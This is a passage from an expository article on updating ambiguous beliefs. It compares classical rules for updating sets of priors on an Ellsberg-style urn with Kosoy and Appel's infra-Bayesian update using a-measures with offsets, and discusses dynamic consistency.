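A filler between 0 and 1 also ranks all acts, but the new preferences may no longer fit maxmin expected utility. With 1/2 on yellow, the bets on black and red are both worth 11/24, so the agent is indifferent. Mixing each bet in equal parts with a sure payoff of 1 on black and red, while keeping 1/2 on yellow, turns the bet on black into (1, 1/2, 1/2), worth 2/3, and the bet on red into (1/2, 1, 1/2), worth 5/8. The agent now prefers the bet on black, although certainty-independence requires it to stay indifferent. Before the mixing, each bet was only as good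 as a sure 4/9 on black and red, less than the 1/2 on yellow, so "not yellow" was bad news. Afterward, neither bet pays less than 1/2 on black or red, so "not yellow" is good news. This switch cannot happen with a filler of 0 or 1, because no payoff in E lies below 0 or above 1.

### When the best-payoff rule is also maximum likelihood

The best-payoff rule gives the same results as maximum likelihood if the set of priors is the core of a convex capacity, the condition under which Dempster's rule and maximum likelihood coincide. A lemma used in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) helps explain why. If a capacity is convex, then for any chain of events, each contained in the next, a single prior in the core gives every event in the chain its lowest probability.

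The lemma, applied to the chain "not E" and "A or not E", shows that some prior gives the bet completed with 1 its worst value and also gives E its highest probability. Maximum likelihood keeps that prior because it gives E its highest probability.

Applied to "A and E" and E, the same lemma gives a result about the geometric rule: the prior that is worst for a bet completed with 0 also gives E its lowest probability. In the urn, the geometric rule selected the composition with the fewest red balls. Augustin and Schollmeyer show that, for convex capacities in general, the geometric rule conditions exactly those priors that gave the event its lowest probability.

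Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that their result gives classical statistics a foundation close to a Bayesian one. An agent that consults only its original preferences, and assumes it would have received the best payoff if the event had not happened, behaves like a statistician who selects the hypothesis that fits the data best. This holds only for agents whose beliefs can be described both by a set of priors and by a convex capacity.

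Cheng shows how the equivalence can fail for other sets. In the example, there are three states, and E consists of the first two. The set of priors contains the uniform measure, a measure that puts 1/2 on each of the first and third states, a measure that puts 1/2 on each of the second and third states, and all mixtures of these. A bet pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Maximum likelihood keeps only the uniform prior, because it gives E the highest probability, 2/3, and so values the bet at 1/2.

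Filling in 1 for the third state makes the bet (1, 0, 1). Its worst expected value is 1/2, under the prior (0, 1/2, 1/2). A sure 1/2, completed the same way, is worth 2/3, so the agent values the bet at less than 1/2. The formula above gives its value as (1/2 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/4. A payoff of 1 in the third state is too low to make the worst prior the one that maximizes the probability of E, because the chance of losing in the second state matters more.

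Raising the filler in the third state to at least 2 solves this. The worst prior for the bet is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the agent values the bet at 1/2, as under maximum likelihood. If the bet paid 2 in the first state, the filler would have to be at least 4. Cheng therefore replaces the best payoff with one that is "sufficiently good" for the act and event in question, and proves that this condition characterizes maximum likelihood for general sets of priors. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that payoffs have no upper limit and that the set has finitely many corners. Outside the convex case, maximum likelihood may therefore require a filler higher than any prize the agent is considering.

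### Why the best payoff counts as pessimistic

Under the pessimistic rule, the agent assumes that it would have received the best possible outcome if E had not occurred, so it is disappointed that E did. Pires reports that Gilboa and Schmeidler call the rule pessimistic for this reason and consider it a good match for someone who is averse to uncertainty. If the agent instead assumes the worst payoff, it is relieved that E occurred. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009) call this version the optimistic rule in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*.

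Augustin and Schollmeyer use the labels the other way round. They call Dempster's rule "very optimistic" because it keeps only the priors that are most plausible given the event, and the geometric rule pessimistic because it relies on the lowest likelihood. The two usages are compatible because Gilboa and Schmeidler's label describes the agent's attitude to the event, and Augustin and Schollmeyer's describes how much the agent trusts the priors that fit it.

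You can't tell from either label which rule puts a lower value on a given bet. In the urn example, Dempster's rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call pessimistic, puts a lower value on the black bet than the geometric rule does, but a higher value on the red bet.

Eichberger and colleagues give the labels a more exact meaning in a model where agents can be partly optimistic. Suppose an agent is about to see a card. It puts a weight of 4/5 on the four suits being equally likely, and divides the remaining 1/5 evenly between the best and the worst outcome of the act it is judging. It then learns that the card is red and is offered a bet that pays 1 on hearts. The bet is worth 3/5 under the worst-payoff rule, 2/5 under Dempster's rule, and 1/2 under the version of the full Bayesian rule for such beliefs.

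Only the full Bayesian version preserves the agent's initial even balance of optimism and pessimism. After any such news, the worst-payoff rule moves all the leftover weight to the best outcome, and Dempster's rule moves it all to the worst. Eichberger and colleagues see this as a reason to favour the full Bayesian version, because learning a fact about the card should not change the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

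For a maxmin agent, however, the argument counts only against the worst-payoff rule, because such an agent puts no weight on the best outcome. If all the leftover 1/5 in the card example goes to the worst outcome, Dempster's rule and the full Bayesian version both value hearts at 1/3. The worst-payoff rule gives 1/2, as though the agent had no doubts about the suits.

### A filler equal to the value of the act

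Pires obtains the full Bayesian rule by letting the filler depend on the act. Suppose that after learning E, the agent is indifferent between f and a sure payoff of y. The axiom requires that before the news, it was also indifferent between a sure y and the act "f on E, y off E". In symbols,

if f is worth y given E, then V(f on E, y off E) = y.

With a set of priors, reasoning by cases can fail, because a payoff outside E may hedge against losses inside it. The axiom resembles such reasoning, since the combined act offers something worth y if E happens and exactly y if it doesn't. It works for the full Bayesian rule because the payoff outside E is y. Under a prior that values f at y given E, both branches are worth y, so the probability of E doesn't affect the combined act's value.

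The proof starts from the expected value of the combined act under a prior p:

p(E) × (expected value of f given E under p) + (1 − p(E)) × y.

This is a weighted average of y and the conditional value of f. Suppose every prior gives E a positive probability, and let m be the lowest conditional value of f over the set. If y equals m, the average is at least y under every prior and exactly y under the prior that attains m, so the combined act is worth y. If y is above m, the average is below y under that same prior. If y is below m, the average is above y under every prior. The only solution is therefore y = m, the value of f under the full Bayesian rule.

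Pires then proves by contradiction that the agent must hold exactly the conditioned priors after the news. If the agent's new set left out a conditioned prior, some act f would have an expected value under that prior below y, the agent's conditional value for f. The act "f on E, y off E" would then have an expected value below y under the original prior, which breaks the axiom. If the new set contained a measure that is not among the conditioned priors, some act f would have a conditional value y below its expected value under every conditioned prior. The combined act would then be worth more than y, which again breaks the axiom. Both steps use the standard fact that, for any measure outside a closed, convex set, some act has a lower expected value under that measure than under any member of the set.

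The second step depends on every prior giving E positive probability. Under a prior with p(E) = 0, the combined act is worth exactly y whatever f pays, so the act can never be worth more than y. The axiom then still guarantees that the agent keeps all the priors it can condition, but it also allows the agent to add other measures to its new set.

In the urn, with y between 0 and 1 on yellow, the bet on black is worth 1/3 + y/4 and the bet on red 1/4 + 5y/12. Setting each equal to y gives

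black: y = 1/3 + y/4, so y = 4/9

red: y = 1/4 + 5y/12, so y = 3/7.

These are the full Bayesian values. For convex capacities, the same method gives a formula for the updated lower probability of any event A. The completed bet pays 1 in "A and E", y outside E, and 0 in "E without A". By the lemma on chains of events, it is worth (1 − y) × lower(A and E) + y × lower(A or not E). Setting this equal to y and solving gives

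lower(A | E) = lower(A and E) / [lower(A and E) + upper(E without A)].

Eichberger and colleagues point out that the full Bayesian rule treats winning and losing symmetrically. Its formula uses both the weight on winning and the weight on losing. The geometric rule rescales only the weight on winning and gives losing the rest, and Dempster's rule does the reverse.

The formula is reliable for bets with two payoffs, but an agent should not discard its set and keep only the updated lower probabilities. According to Pires, the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray showed that these lower probabilities don't generally determine the set of conditioned priors. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) explains what this means for models that use only capacities. Their counterpart of the full Bayesian rule, named after Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, enlarges the conditioned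 set to include every probability measure compatible with its lower probabilities. An act with three or more payoffs can therefore have a lower value under that rule than under Pires's.

### Why no common filler gives the full Bayesian rule

The solutions for black and red require different payoffs on the same yellow balls. We can test whether a common filler would produce both values by finding, for each bet, the sure amount on black and red that is as good as the bet when both have the same payoff on yellow. For fillers of 0 and 1, this amount equals the value in the earlier formula.

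| Payoff filled in on yellow | Sure amount as good as black | Sure amount as good as red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| 3/7 | 22/49 | 3/7 |
| 4/9 | 4/9 | 35/81 |
| 1/2 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

As the filler rises, the value of black falls until both equal 4/9, and then the value stays there. The value of red stays at 3/7 until the filler reaches 3/7, and then rises. A filler common to both would have to be at least 4/9 and at most 3/7, which is impossible because 4/9 is larger than 3/7.

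In both columns, the full Bayesian value is the lowest entry, as it always is. If m is the lowest conditional value of f, then under every prior, f completed with any filler is worth at least as much as a sure m completed with the same filler. So no filler can make f worth less than m given E, and a filler of m makes it worth exactly m.

These assumptions bear on the dispute about pessimism. Pires considers the full Bayesian rule the most appropriate for a conservative agent, who would reject a prior only if sure it was false. Gilboa and Schmeidler also appeal to caution, but to support the best-payoff rule. Pires has the stronger case if caution means assigning low values to uncertain acts, since the full Bayesian rule never values an act more highly than a rule that assumes a different payoff would. The best-payoff rule fits better if caution means regarding the news as a disappointment.

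Cheng treats the two axioms as versions of one principle. If the agent is indifferent between f and a sure x after learning E, she should also have been indifferent before learning E when both acts had the same payoff, the filler, outside E. A maxmin agent can't satisfy this for every filler. The full Bayesian rule satisfies it when the filler is x, and maximum likelihood does when the filler is sufficiently good. The relative maximum-likelihood rule, which mixes the two rules with a weight w, relaxes both requirements.

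With w = 1/2, for instance, the agent values red at 1/2 after the news. If yellow pays 1/2, the completed bet on red is worth 11/24 beforehand, which is 1/24 less than a sure 1/2. If yellow pays 1, the bet is worth 2/3, which is 1/24 more than the 5/8 that a sure 1/2 on black and red is worth with the same 1 on yellow. The shortfall and the surplus balance when each is weighted 1/2, and Cheng uses this balance in general to recover w from the agent's preferences.

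Under these rules, the agent imagines the best payoff, the worst payoff, or one that matches the act, regardless of what it would have received for a yellow ball. The remaining option is to use the real payoff. The agent then repeats the comparisons behind its original plans, so it carries out both plans. To do this, it has to give up consequentialism and keep a record of what it could have received in the branch that did not happen. The rules that Hanany and Klibanoff propose use that information to choose which priors to condition, so the choice depends on the available acts and the one the agent had chosen. Infra-Bayesian updating instead stores the expected value of the unobserved branch alongside each measure.

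## How does infra-Bayesian updating keep account of the unobserved branch?

When an infra-Bayesian agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it removes yellow from each prior and records how much it had expected to receive from yellow under that prior. The recorded amount is larger for a prior with many yellow balls than for one with few. The agent adds this amount to the value of every bet under that prior, so the payoff on yellow can still affect which prior is worst for a bet and which bet is best.

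Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as part of Kosoy's work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, where Appel uses the pen name Diffractor, starts from the problem that the real world is too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe in full. They therefore let a hypothesis be a set of measures that settles only some of the world's properties.

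### Measures with an offset

The basic object of the theory is an a-measure, short for affine measure. It is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, gives each state a weight of at least 0, like a probability measure, but the weights need not sum to 1. The second part, b, is a number of at least 0 called the offset. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the pair values an act f at

m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs of f, each multiplied by the weight of its state. A set H of such pairs values an act by its worst case:

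V(f) = min over (m, b) in H of [m(f) + b].

An ordinary prior is a pair with a total weight of 1 and an offset of 0. If H contains only such pairs, the formula is maxmin expected utility.

An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of a-measures under which a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. By convention, it also includes every other pair that can be added without changing the value of any act, so that two sets that give every act the same value are identical. Some of the added pairs have negative weights, which Diffractor and Vanessa compare to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics because they appear in intermediate steps but not in the results. The added pairs don't affect the agent's choices, so the examples below leave them out.

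### The update in four steps

Suppose the agent learns that E has happened. As in the previous section, h is an act that supplies the payoffs outside E, but here these are the payoffs the agent would really have received. The agent treats every pair (m, b) in its set as follows:

1. It cuts the measure down to E by deleting the weight on all other states.
2. It adds the expected payoff from the deleted states, m(h off E), to the offset.
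3. It subtracts a constant from every offset, the largest one that leaves no offset negative.
4. It divides all weights and offsets by a common factor, so that a sure payoff of 1 is again worth 1.

The constant in the third step equals V(0 on E, h off E), the value the agent gave beforehand to receiving nothing in E and h elsewhere. In Appel and Kosoy's formula, the whole update is

(m, b) → (1/P) × (m cut down to E, b + m(h off E) − V(0 on E, h off E)),

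with the factor

P = V(1 on E, h off E) − V(0 on E, h off E).

The last two steps treat all pairs alike, so they never change how the agent ranks two acts. The first two steps, which Appel and Kosoy call the raw update, determine its choices. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the raw update is linear, so it creates no new corners in the set. A program can therefore store and update only the corners.

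The values before and after the news are related by a simple equation. For every act f,

V(f on E, h off E) = V(0 on E, h off E) + P × V(f given E).

The left side is the value of the whole plan before the news. On the right, only V(f given E) depends on f. So if P is positive, f is worth more than another act after the news exactly when the plan that includes f was worth more before it. An agent that chose the best plan before the news therefore has no reason to change it afterward. With a single prior, the equation is the usual split of expected value into the part from E and the part from outside E.

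The same steps work for unreliable observations. Suppose a witness reports "not yellow" for every black or red ball and for a quarter of the yellow ones. After that report, a quarter of the weight on yellow stays in the measure. The other three quarters, multiplied by the payoff the agent would have received without the report, go into the offset.

### The urn when yellow pays 1/2

In the urn example, the set of priors has two corners, the urn with 30 red balls and the urn with 50. If yellow pays 1/2, the bets on black and red are both worth 11/24 before the agent observes anything. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow.

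| Step | Urn with 30 red balls | Urn with 50 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | black 1/3, red 1/4, yellow 5/12, offset 0 | black 1/3, red 5/12, yellow 1/4, offset 0 |
| Delete yellow | black 1/3, red 1/4, offset 0 | black 1/3, red 5/12, offset 0 |
| Add the expected payoff on yellow | black 1/3, red 1/4, offset 5/24 | black 1/3, red 5/12, offset 1/8 |
| Subtract 1/8 | black 1/3, red 1/4, offset 1/12 | black 1/3, red 5/12, offset 0 |
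| Divide by 2/3 | black 1/2, red 3/8, offset 1/8 | black 1/2, red 5/8, offset 0 |

The urn with 30 red balls has 50 yellow ones, so its offset grows by 5/12 × 1/2 = 5/24. The other urn has 30 yellow balls, so its offset grows by 1/8, which is the most the agent can subtract from both offsets. To find the factor, the agent evaluates an act that is worth 1 if the ball is black or red and 1/2 if it is yellow. The worst case is the urn with 50 yellow balls, where the act is worth 7/12 + 5/24 = 19/24. Subtracting 1/8 gives a factor of 2/3.

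The bet on black is now worth 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 under the first pair and 1/2 under the second, so its value is 1/2. The bet on red is worth 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 under the first pair and 5/8 under the second, so its value is also 1/2. The agent is indifferent between the bets, as it was before the news. These figures agree with the equation from the previous subsection, since 1/8 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 11/24.

A bet with a value of 1/2 on this new scale is as good as a sure payoff of 4/9, the amount that matched both bets in the previous section when the filler was 1/2. The rescaling fixes only the values of a sure 0 and a sure 1, so the value of any other sure payoff can differ from its amount. For example, a sure 1/2 on black and red is worth 9/16 under both pairs, more than either bet.

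With other payoffs on yellow, the same steps give different pairs. Each pair is listed as black, red, offset.

| Yellow pays | Factor | Pair from 30 red balls | Pair from 50 red balls | Value of black | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/12 | 4/7, 3/7, 0 | 4/7, 5/7, 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 5/8, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/9, 1/3, 2/9 | 4/9, 5/9, 0 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

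The agent bets on black when yellow would have paid 0 and on red when yellow would have paid 1, as it had planned. The first row contains the values of the geometric rule, and the last row contains those of Dempster's rule.

In each of those two rows, one pair is redundant. If yellow pays 0, the second pair never gives an act a lower value than the first, because it has the same weight on black and more on red. That leaves a single ordinary prior, 4/7 and 3/7. If yellow pays 1, the first pair is redundant. It has 2/9 less weight on red than the second, but its offset of 2/9 makes up for this because red can pay at most 1. If yellow pays 1/2, the agent needs both pairs. The first gives the lower value when an act pays more than 1/2 on red, and the second does when it pays less.

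### What goes wrong without the offset

If the agent deletes the offset of 1/8 in the middle row, the bet on black is still worth 1/2, but the bet on red falls to 3/8. The agent now prefers black, although it had judged the two plans equally good. Deleting the offsets amounts to assuming that yellow would have paid nothing.

With a small change to the prizes, this becomes a real loss by the agent's own earlier standard. If the bet on black pays 19/20 instead of 1, then before the news the plan to bet on red is worth 55/120 and the plan to bet on black is worth 53/120. After the news, red is still better if the agent keeps the offsets, since red is worth 1/2 and black 19/40. Without the offsets, red is worth only 3/8, so the agent switches to black, the plan it had considered worse before the news.

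In the urn, the priors differ in how likely they made the news, so the offset might seem to be just another way of taking likelihood into account. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which likelihood plays no role. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

- In COPY, it receives 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
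- In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 1/2 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" after tails is best in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. If it also says "tails" after heads, its expected payoff is 1/2 in COPY and 3/4 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" after heads, its expected payoff is 1 in COPY and 1/4 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" after heads therefore has the better worst case, 1/2 rather than 1/4.

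The coin then comes up heads, which had a probability of 1/2 in both environments. Each reply now pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that uses the full Bayesian rule is indifferent. An agent that uses maximum likelihood is also indifferent, because that rule keeps both environments. The infra-Bayesian update adds offsets of 1/2 for COPY and 1/4 for REVERSE HEADS. Before rescaling, "heads" is worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 1/4 = 1/4 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" is worth 1/2 and 3/4. The agent therefore says "tails", as planned.

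The offsets depend on the agent's plan for the other branch. If it had planned to say "heads" after tails, it would have expected a payoff of 0 from that branch in COPY, so the offsets would be 0 and 1/4. Saying "heads" after heads would then have a worst case of 1/4 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". To update correctly, the agent must therefore know what it would have done in the other branch. In the urn example, a contract fixes the payoff on yellow, but in a long decision problem the agent has to work out or remember a policy for every unobserved branch.

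### Why the result is not a set of priors

After the news, with yellow paying 1/2, the two pairs in the urn have total weights of 7/8 and 9/8. No set of ordinary priors on black and red gives all acts the same values as these pairs, because the values violate certainty-independence, as the previous section showed for a filler of 1/2. Appel and Kosoy therefore enlarge the class of beliefs so that the updated preferences stay within it.

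The larger class keeps uncertainty aversion. Under any set of a-measures, a mixture of two acts is worth at least the corresponding average of their values, because the minimum of several linear functions is concave. Appel and Kosoy prove conversely that if a way of valuing acts is concave in this sense, never falls when payoffs rise, changes continuously (in a suitably strong sense), and values a sure 0 at 0 and a sure 1 at 1, then exactly one infradistribution produces it. The update fixes the payoffs outside E, subtracts a constant and rescales. Together these steps preserve the required properties, so updating an infradistribution gives another infradistribution unless the factor P is zero.

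The agent can therefore apply the same rule again when it learns something more. If it uses the same payoffs h throughout, learning one event and then another has the same effect as learning both at once. If the payoffs outside the events change between the two updates, each excluded state keeps the payoff it had when the agent excluded it.

In Kovach's example, a ball is red, blue, green or white, and the set consists of mixtures of (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2). The agent learns first that the ball is not white and then that it is not green. The order of these two facts changed the result under maximum likelihood but does not change the infra-Bayesian result.

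Suppose white and green would each have paid 1. After the first report, the infra-Bayesian agent has the corner pairs (2/9, 2/9, 5/9) with offset 0 and (2/3, 2/9, 0) with offset 1/9. It keeps the second pair because it is still the worst case for a bet on green. After the second report, the agent has (1/4, 1/4) with offset 1/2 and (3/4, 1/4) with offset 0. A bet on red is worth 3/4 under both pairs. The agent ends with the same two pairs if it hears the reports together or in reverse order.

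### What the rescaling factor measures

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed event E. Infra-Bayesian updating divides instead by the factor P, which measures how much the agent still has at stake in E. P is the difference in value between receiving the best payoff throughout E and receiving the worst, with the payoffs elsewhere held fixed. With a single prior p, this difference is p(E).

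In the urn, if yellow pays y, the factor is 7/12 + y/6. Because the factor depends on what yellow pays, it is not a probability of "not yellow". It equals the event's lower probability, 7/12, when y is 0 and its upper probability, 3/4, when y is 1. For values in between, the two terms in the difference have different worst priors. With y = 1/2, the first term comes from the urn with 50 yellow balls and the second from the urn with 30.

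This matters when an agent gives probabilities to several hypotheses, each of which is itself an infradistribution. The agent values an act by the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy prove a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for this case. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and then changes its weight from w_i to

w_i P_i / (w_1 P_1 + w_2 P_2 + ...).

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the urn described so far and 1/2 to an urn that certainly contains 40 black, 20 red and 60 yellow balls. The second hypothesis is a single prior, so its factor is 1/2 whatever yellow pays. If yellow pays 1/2, the first hypothesis has a factor of 2/3, and its weight rises to 4/7. Its weight rises to 7/13 if yellow pays 0 and to 3/5 if yellow pays 1.

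This makes no sense as a judgement about which urn is on the table, because the prize for a yellow ball is not evidence about the urn. The new weights combine how well a hypothesis predicted the news with how much the agent's remaining choices matter if it is true. They also depend partly on the rescaling, since an agent that stops after the raw update can keep the original weights of 1/2 and will make the same choices. So one should not read the updated weights as the agent's degrees of belief in the hypotheses.

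### When the update fails

The update is undefined when P is zero. In that case the agent's worst-case value is the same whether it receives the best or the worst payoff in E, so nothing it does after observing E changes that value. The Bayesian counterpart is conditioning on an event of probability zero. If the agent has several hypotheses, those with a factor of zero drop out, and the update is undefined only when all of them do.

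Whether the update fails depends on the payoffs as well as the priors. Suppose the agent considers every composition from 0 to 80 red balls possible and learns that the ball is red. If black and yellow would have paid 0, the normalizing factor is zero and the update fails, because under the urn with no red balls the agent receives nothing, no matter what red pays. If black and yellow would have paid 1/2, the factor is 1/3 and the update works. In that case, the urn with no red balls gives a corner pair with weight 0 on red and offset 1, and the urn with 80 gives one with weight 2 and offset 0.

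Under these pairs, a payoff of x on red is worth 2x or 1, whichever is smaller. The agent is therefore indifferent between receiving 1/2 and receiving 1, even though it knows the ball is red. An urn with no red balls could not have produced this observation, but its offset still limits the value of every act. The agent was also indifferent before the draw, because a higher prize for red does not improve the worst case, and the update preserves that indifference. Under the full Bayesian rule, with Grove and Halpern's convention of dropping priors that assign the event probability zero, the agent would take the higher payoff. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid the problem by leaving such extreme priors out of its initial set.

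### How much of the rule was already in Gilboa and Schmeidler's work?

Kosoy has said that the correct update rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, in terms of preferences between acts instead of a-measures. The paper, which first circulated in 1991, contains the family of rules that fill in a fixed act h outside E.

Her statement is right about any single update. Solving for V(f given E) in the equation that relates the values before and after the news gives the previous section's formula for the rule that fills in h. Once h is given, an infra-Bayesian agent ranks acts in E exactly as the corresponding rule in Gilboa and Schmeidler's family does.

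The two theories differ in where h comes from. Gilboa and Schmeidler fix it in advance, which keeps their rules consequentialist. For Appel and Kosoy, h has to be the real payoff, so it changes from one decision problem to another. The agent's choice after the same news therefore changes too.

The a-measures add a way to store the result. An agent that has only its original preferences must return to them after each piece of news and complete every act on all the branches it has excluded. With a-measures, it can summarize those branches in one number, an offset, for each corner of the set and discard the rest. The summary is valid only while the payoffs and plans for those branches stay fixed, because the agent can't recalculate an offset after forgetting the states behind it. Kosoy sees some advantages in this formulation of the rule but considers the main novelty to be the combination of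 sets of priors with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the rewards their actions bring.

### Do learning agents need the update?

Kosoy has also doubted whether the update rule is necessary for that combination. When a commenter suggested that the rule gives infra-Bayesian agents their performance guarantees, she replied that she wasn't sure. She thought a good update rule was nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. She also left open how general an infradistribution needs to be, since her first results on learning pointed to a class even narrower than ordinary sets of priors.

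Her later work is consistent with this doubt. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, called arms. A hypothesis unknown to the agent assigns each arm a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The agent's regret is its total shortfall from the highest reward that someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee.

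Kosoy and Pathak construct a computationally feasible agent for a class of problems in which linear equations restrict the average outcome of each arm. The agent's regret over T rounds grows roughly as the square root of T. Several slightly more general classes are computationally intractable.

Their simplest algorithm uses no offsets and no conditioning. The agent plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the region it had considered possible, it enlarges the region. It then chooses the arm with the best worst case over the current region. Updating a set of priors by Bayes' rule instead rules out states as evidence comes in. The agent doesn't need offsets because rewards add up over rounds and the adversary chooses again each round, so a reward in one round cannot hedge against a loss in another. In the urn, by contrast, the payoff on yellow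 hedged the bet on red.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also represents hypotheses as sets of distributions. In one class of decision problems, a hypothesis restricts what follows from one recommended action in each state and allows every distribution for the other actions.

Expositions have moved in the same direction. The original sequence of posts now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete and refers readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses ordinary sets of priors for the core of the theory. Only the last part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, goes beyond these sets. It replaces a-measures with "contributions", which are measures whose total weight is at most 1, and scores outcomes by losses instead of payoffs. To handle problems in which another party predicts what the agent will do, such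 as counterfactual mugging, it compares whole policies before any observation.

Contributions have no separate offset because their missing weight partly replaces it. Missing weight adds no loss, so it counts as if the agent had received the best payoff, 1. A contribution is therefore equivalent to an a-measure whose offset equals the missing weight. In the urn, the raw update produces exactly such a-measures when yellow pays 1. The measures on black and red are missing weights of 5/12 and 1/4, which are also their offsets. When yellow pays 1/2, the offsets are half the missing weight, and a contribution on black and red alone cannot represent them.

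Aryal and colleagues use the update with offsets in what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. They first confirmed that the agent reduces to Bayesian learning when it has a single a-measure. In four two-armed problems, its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

In a further experiment, one arm paid 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm could also lose 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned none and prepared for the worse case. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian prior for risk was 1%, the Bayesian agent that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. With a correct prior of 99%,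 the two performed the same. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian prior was correct, the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse, with a median regret of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

These results support planning for the worst case when a prior may be badly wrong, but they are little evidence about the offset. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with agents that had a single prior, not with one that had the same set and updated it by the full Bayesian rule. Their version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor anticipates the agent's choice, doesn't test the update either, because the agent knows the whole set-up and has nothing to learn. They also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that the implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and can't do multi-step planning. They leave to future work the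 kind of problem where the offset matters most, in which the choice after one observation has to fit the plan for a different observation.

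## Which rules carry out the plan made before the news?

An agent is dynamically consistent if, once the news arrives, it still wants to do what it had planned to do in that case. In the urn example, the agent abandons one of its two plans under each classical rule but keeps both under the infra-Bayesian update.

### Two strengths of dynamic consistency

Suppose the agent chooses a plan g from a set of feasible acts and then learns that E has happened. Hanany and Klibanoff adopt a weak form of dynamic consistency, which requires g to be at least as good, given E, as every feasible act that has the same payoffs as g outside E.

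The strong form covers the whole ranking of those acts. If f and f′ are feasible, both match g outside E, and f was at least as good as f′ before the news, then f must be at least as good as f′ given E. This implies the weak form, because g was at least as good as every feasible act when the agent chose it.

Both forms compare only acts that match the plan outside E. Without this restriction, they would rule out sensible behaviour. If someone divides a fixed budget between bets on black, red and yellow and then learns that the ball is not yellow, they will wish they had bet nothing on yellow. This regret about money already lost doesn't show that the original division was a mistake or that the person has changed plans.

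Hanany and Klibanoff defend the weak form by arguing that an agent can abandon only a plan it had adopted. Its ranking of two options it had already rejected does not affect whether it follows the plan. The strong form matters more if the planned option might become unavailable, because the agent would then have to use its ranking of the others.

### The reversals in the urn

The table shows what the agent does under each rule in the two urn situations, and the worst-case value of that behaviour, judged before the draw.

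| Rule | Yellow pays 0 (plan: black, worth 1/3) | Yellow pays 1 (plan: red, worth 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | keeps black, 1/3 | switches to black, 7/12 |
| Maximum likelihood | switches to red, 1/4 | keeps red, 2/3 |
| Dempster's | switches to red, 1/4 | keeps red, 2/3 |
| Geometric | keeps black, 1/3 | switches to black, 7/12 |
| Infra-Bayesian | keeps black, 1/3 | keeps red, 2/3 |

Every switch lowers the value by 1/12. More generally, if yellow pays y, the two plans differ in value by |2y − 1|/12. The full Bayesian agent loses this amount when y is above 1/2, and the maximum-likelihood agent loses it when y is below 1/2. The loss approaches zero as y approaches 1/2, where the two plans are equally good.

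When yellow pays 1, switching from red to black lowers the expected payoff by 1/12 if the urn has 50 red balls and raises it by 1/12 if the urn has 30, so the agent doesn't lose for certain. But the switch is still a loss by the agent's own earlier standard, which judged each plan by its worst case.

### Why the agent would pay to bind itself

The agent can predict the switch before the draw, because it knows its update rule and knows that "not yellow" is the only news that will leave it with a choice that matters. A full Bayesian agent can therefore work out that it will bet on black even if yellow pays 1, so its prospects are worth 7/12 instead of 2/3.

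Suppose someone offers to place the bet on red for the agent now, for a fee payable whatever the colour of the ball. The fee lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount in every state, so it lowers the value of the bet by that amount. The agent should accept any fee below 1/12. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that such an agent would also strictly prefer to choose without hearing the news.

The contract must be hard to undo. After the news, the agent values black at 4/9 and red at 3/7, so it would pay up to 1/63 to get out of the bet on red. If it expects to be able to get out at such a price, it will not pay for the contract.

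Economists call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its later choices correctly and plans around them, an approach that goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. Such an agent foresees the loss, but without a contract it still bets on black and gets only 7/12 by its earlier standard.

When the agent made its plan, it had already taken into account the case in which the ball is not yellow. It knows more after the news, but that is no reason to trust its later judgement over the plan.

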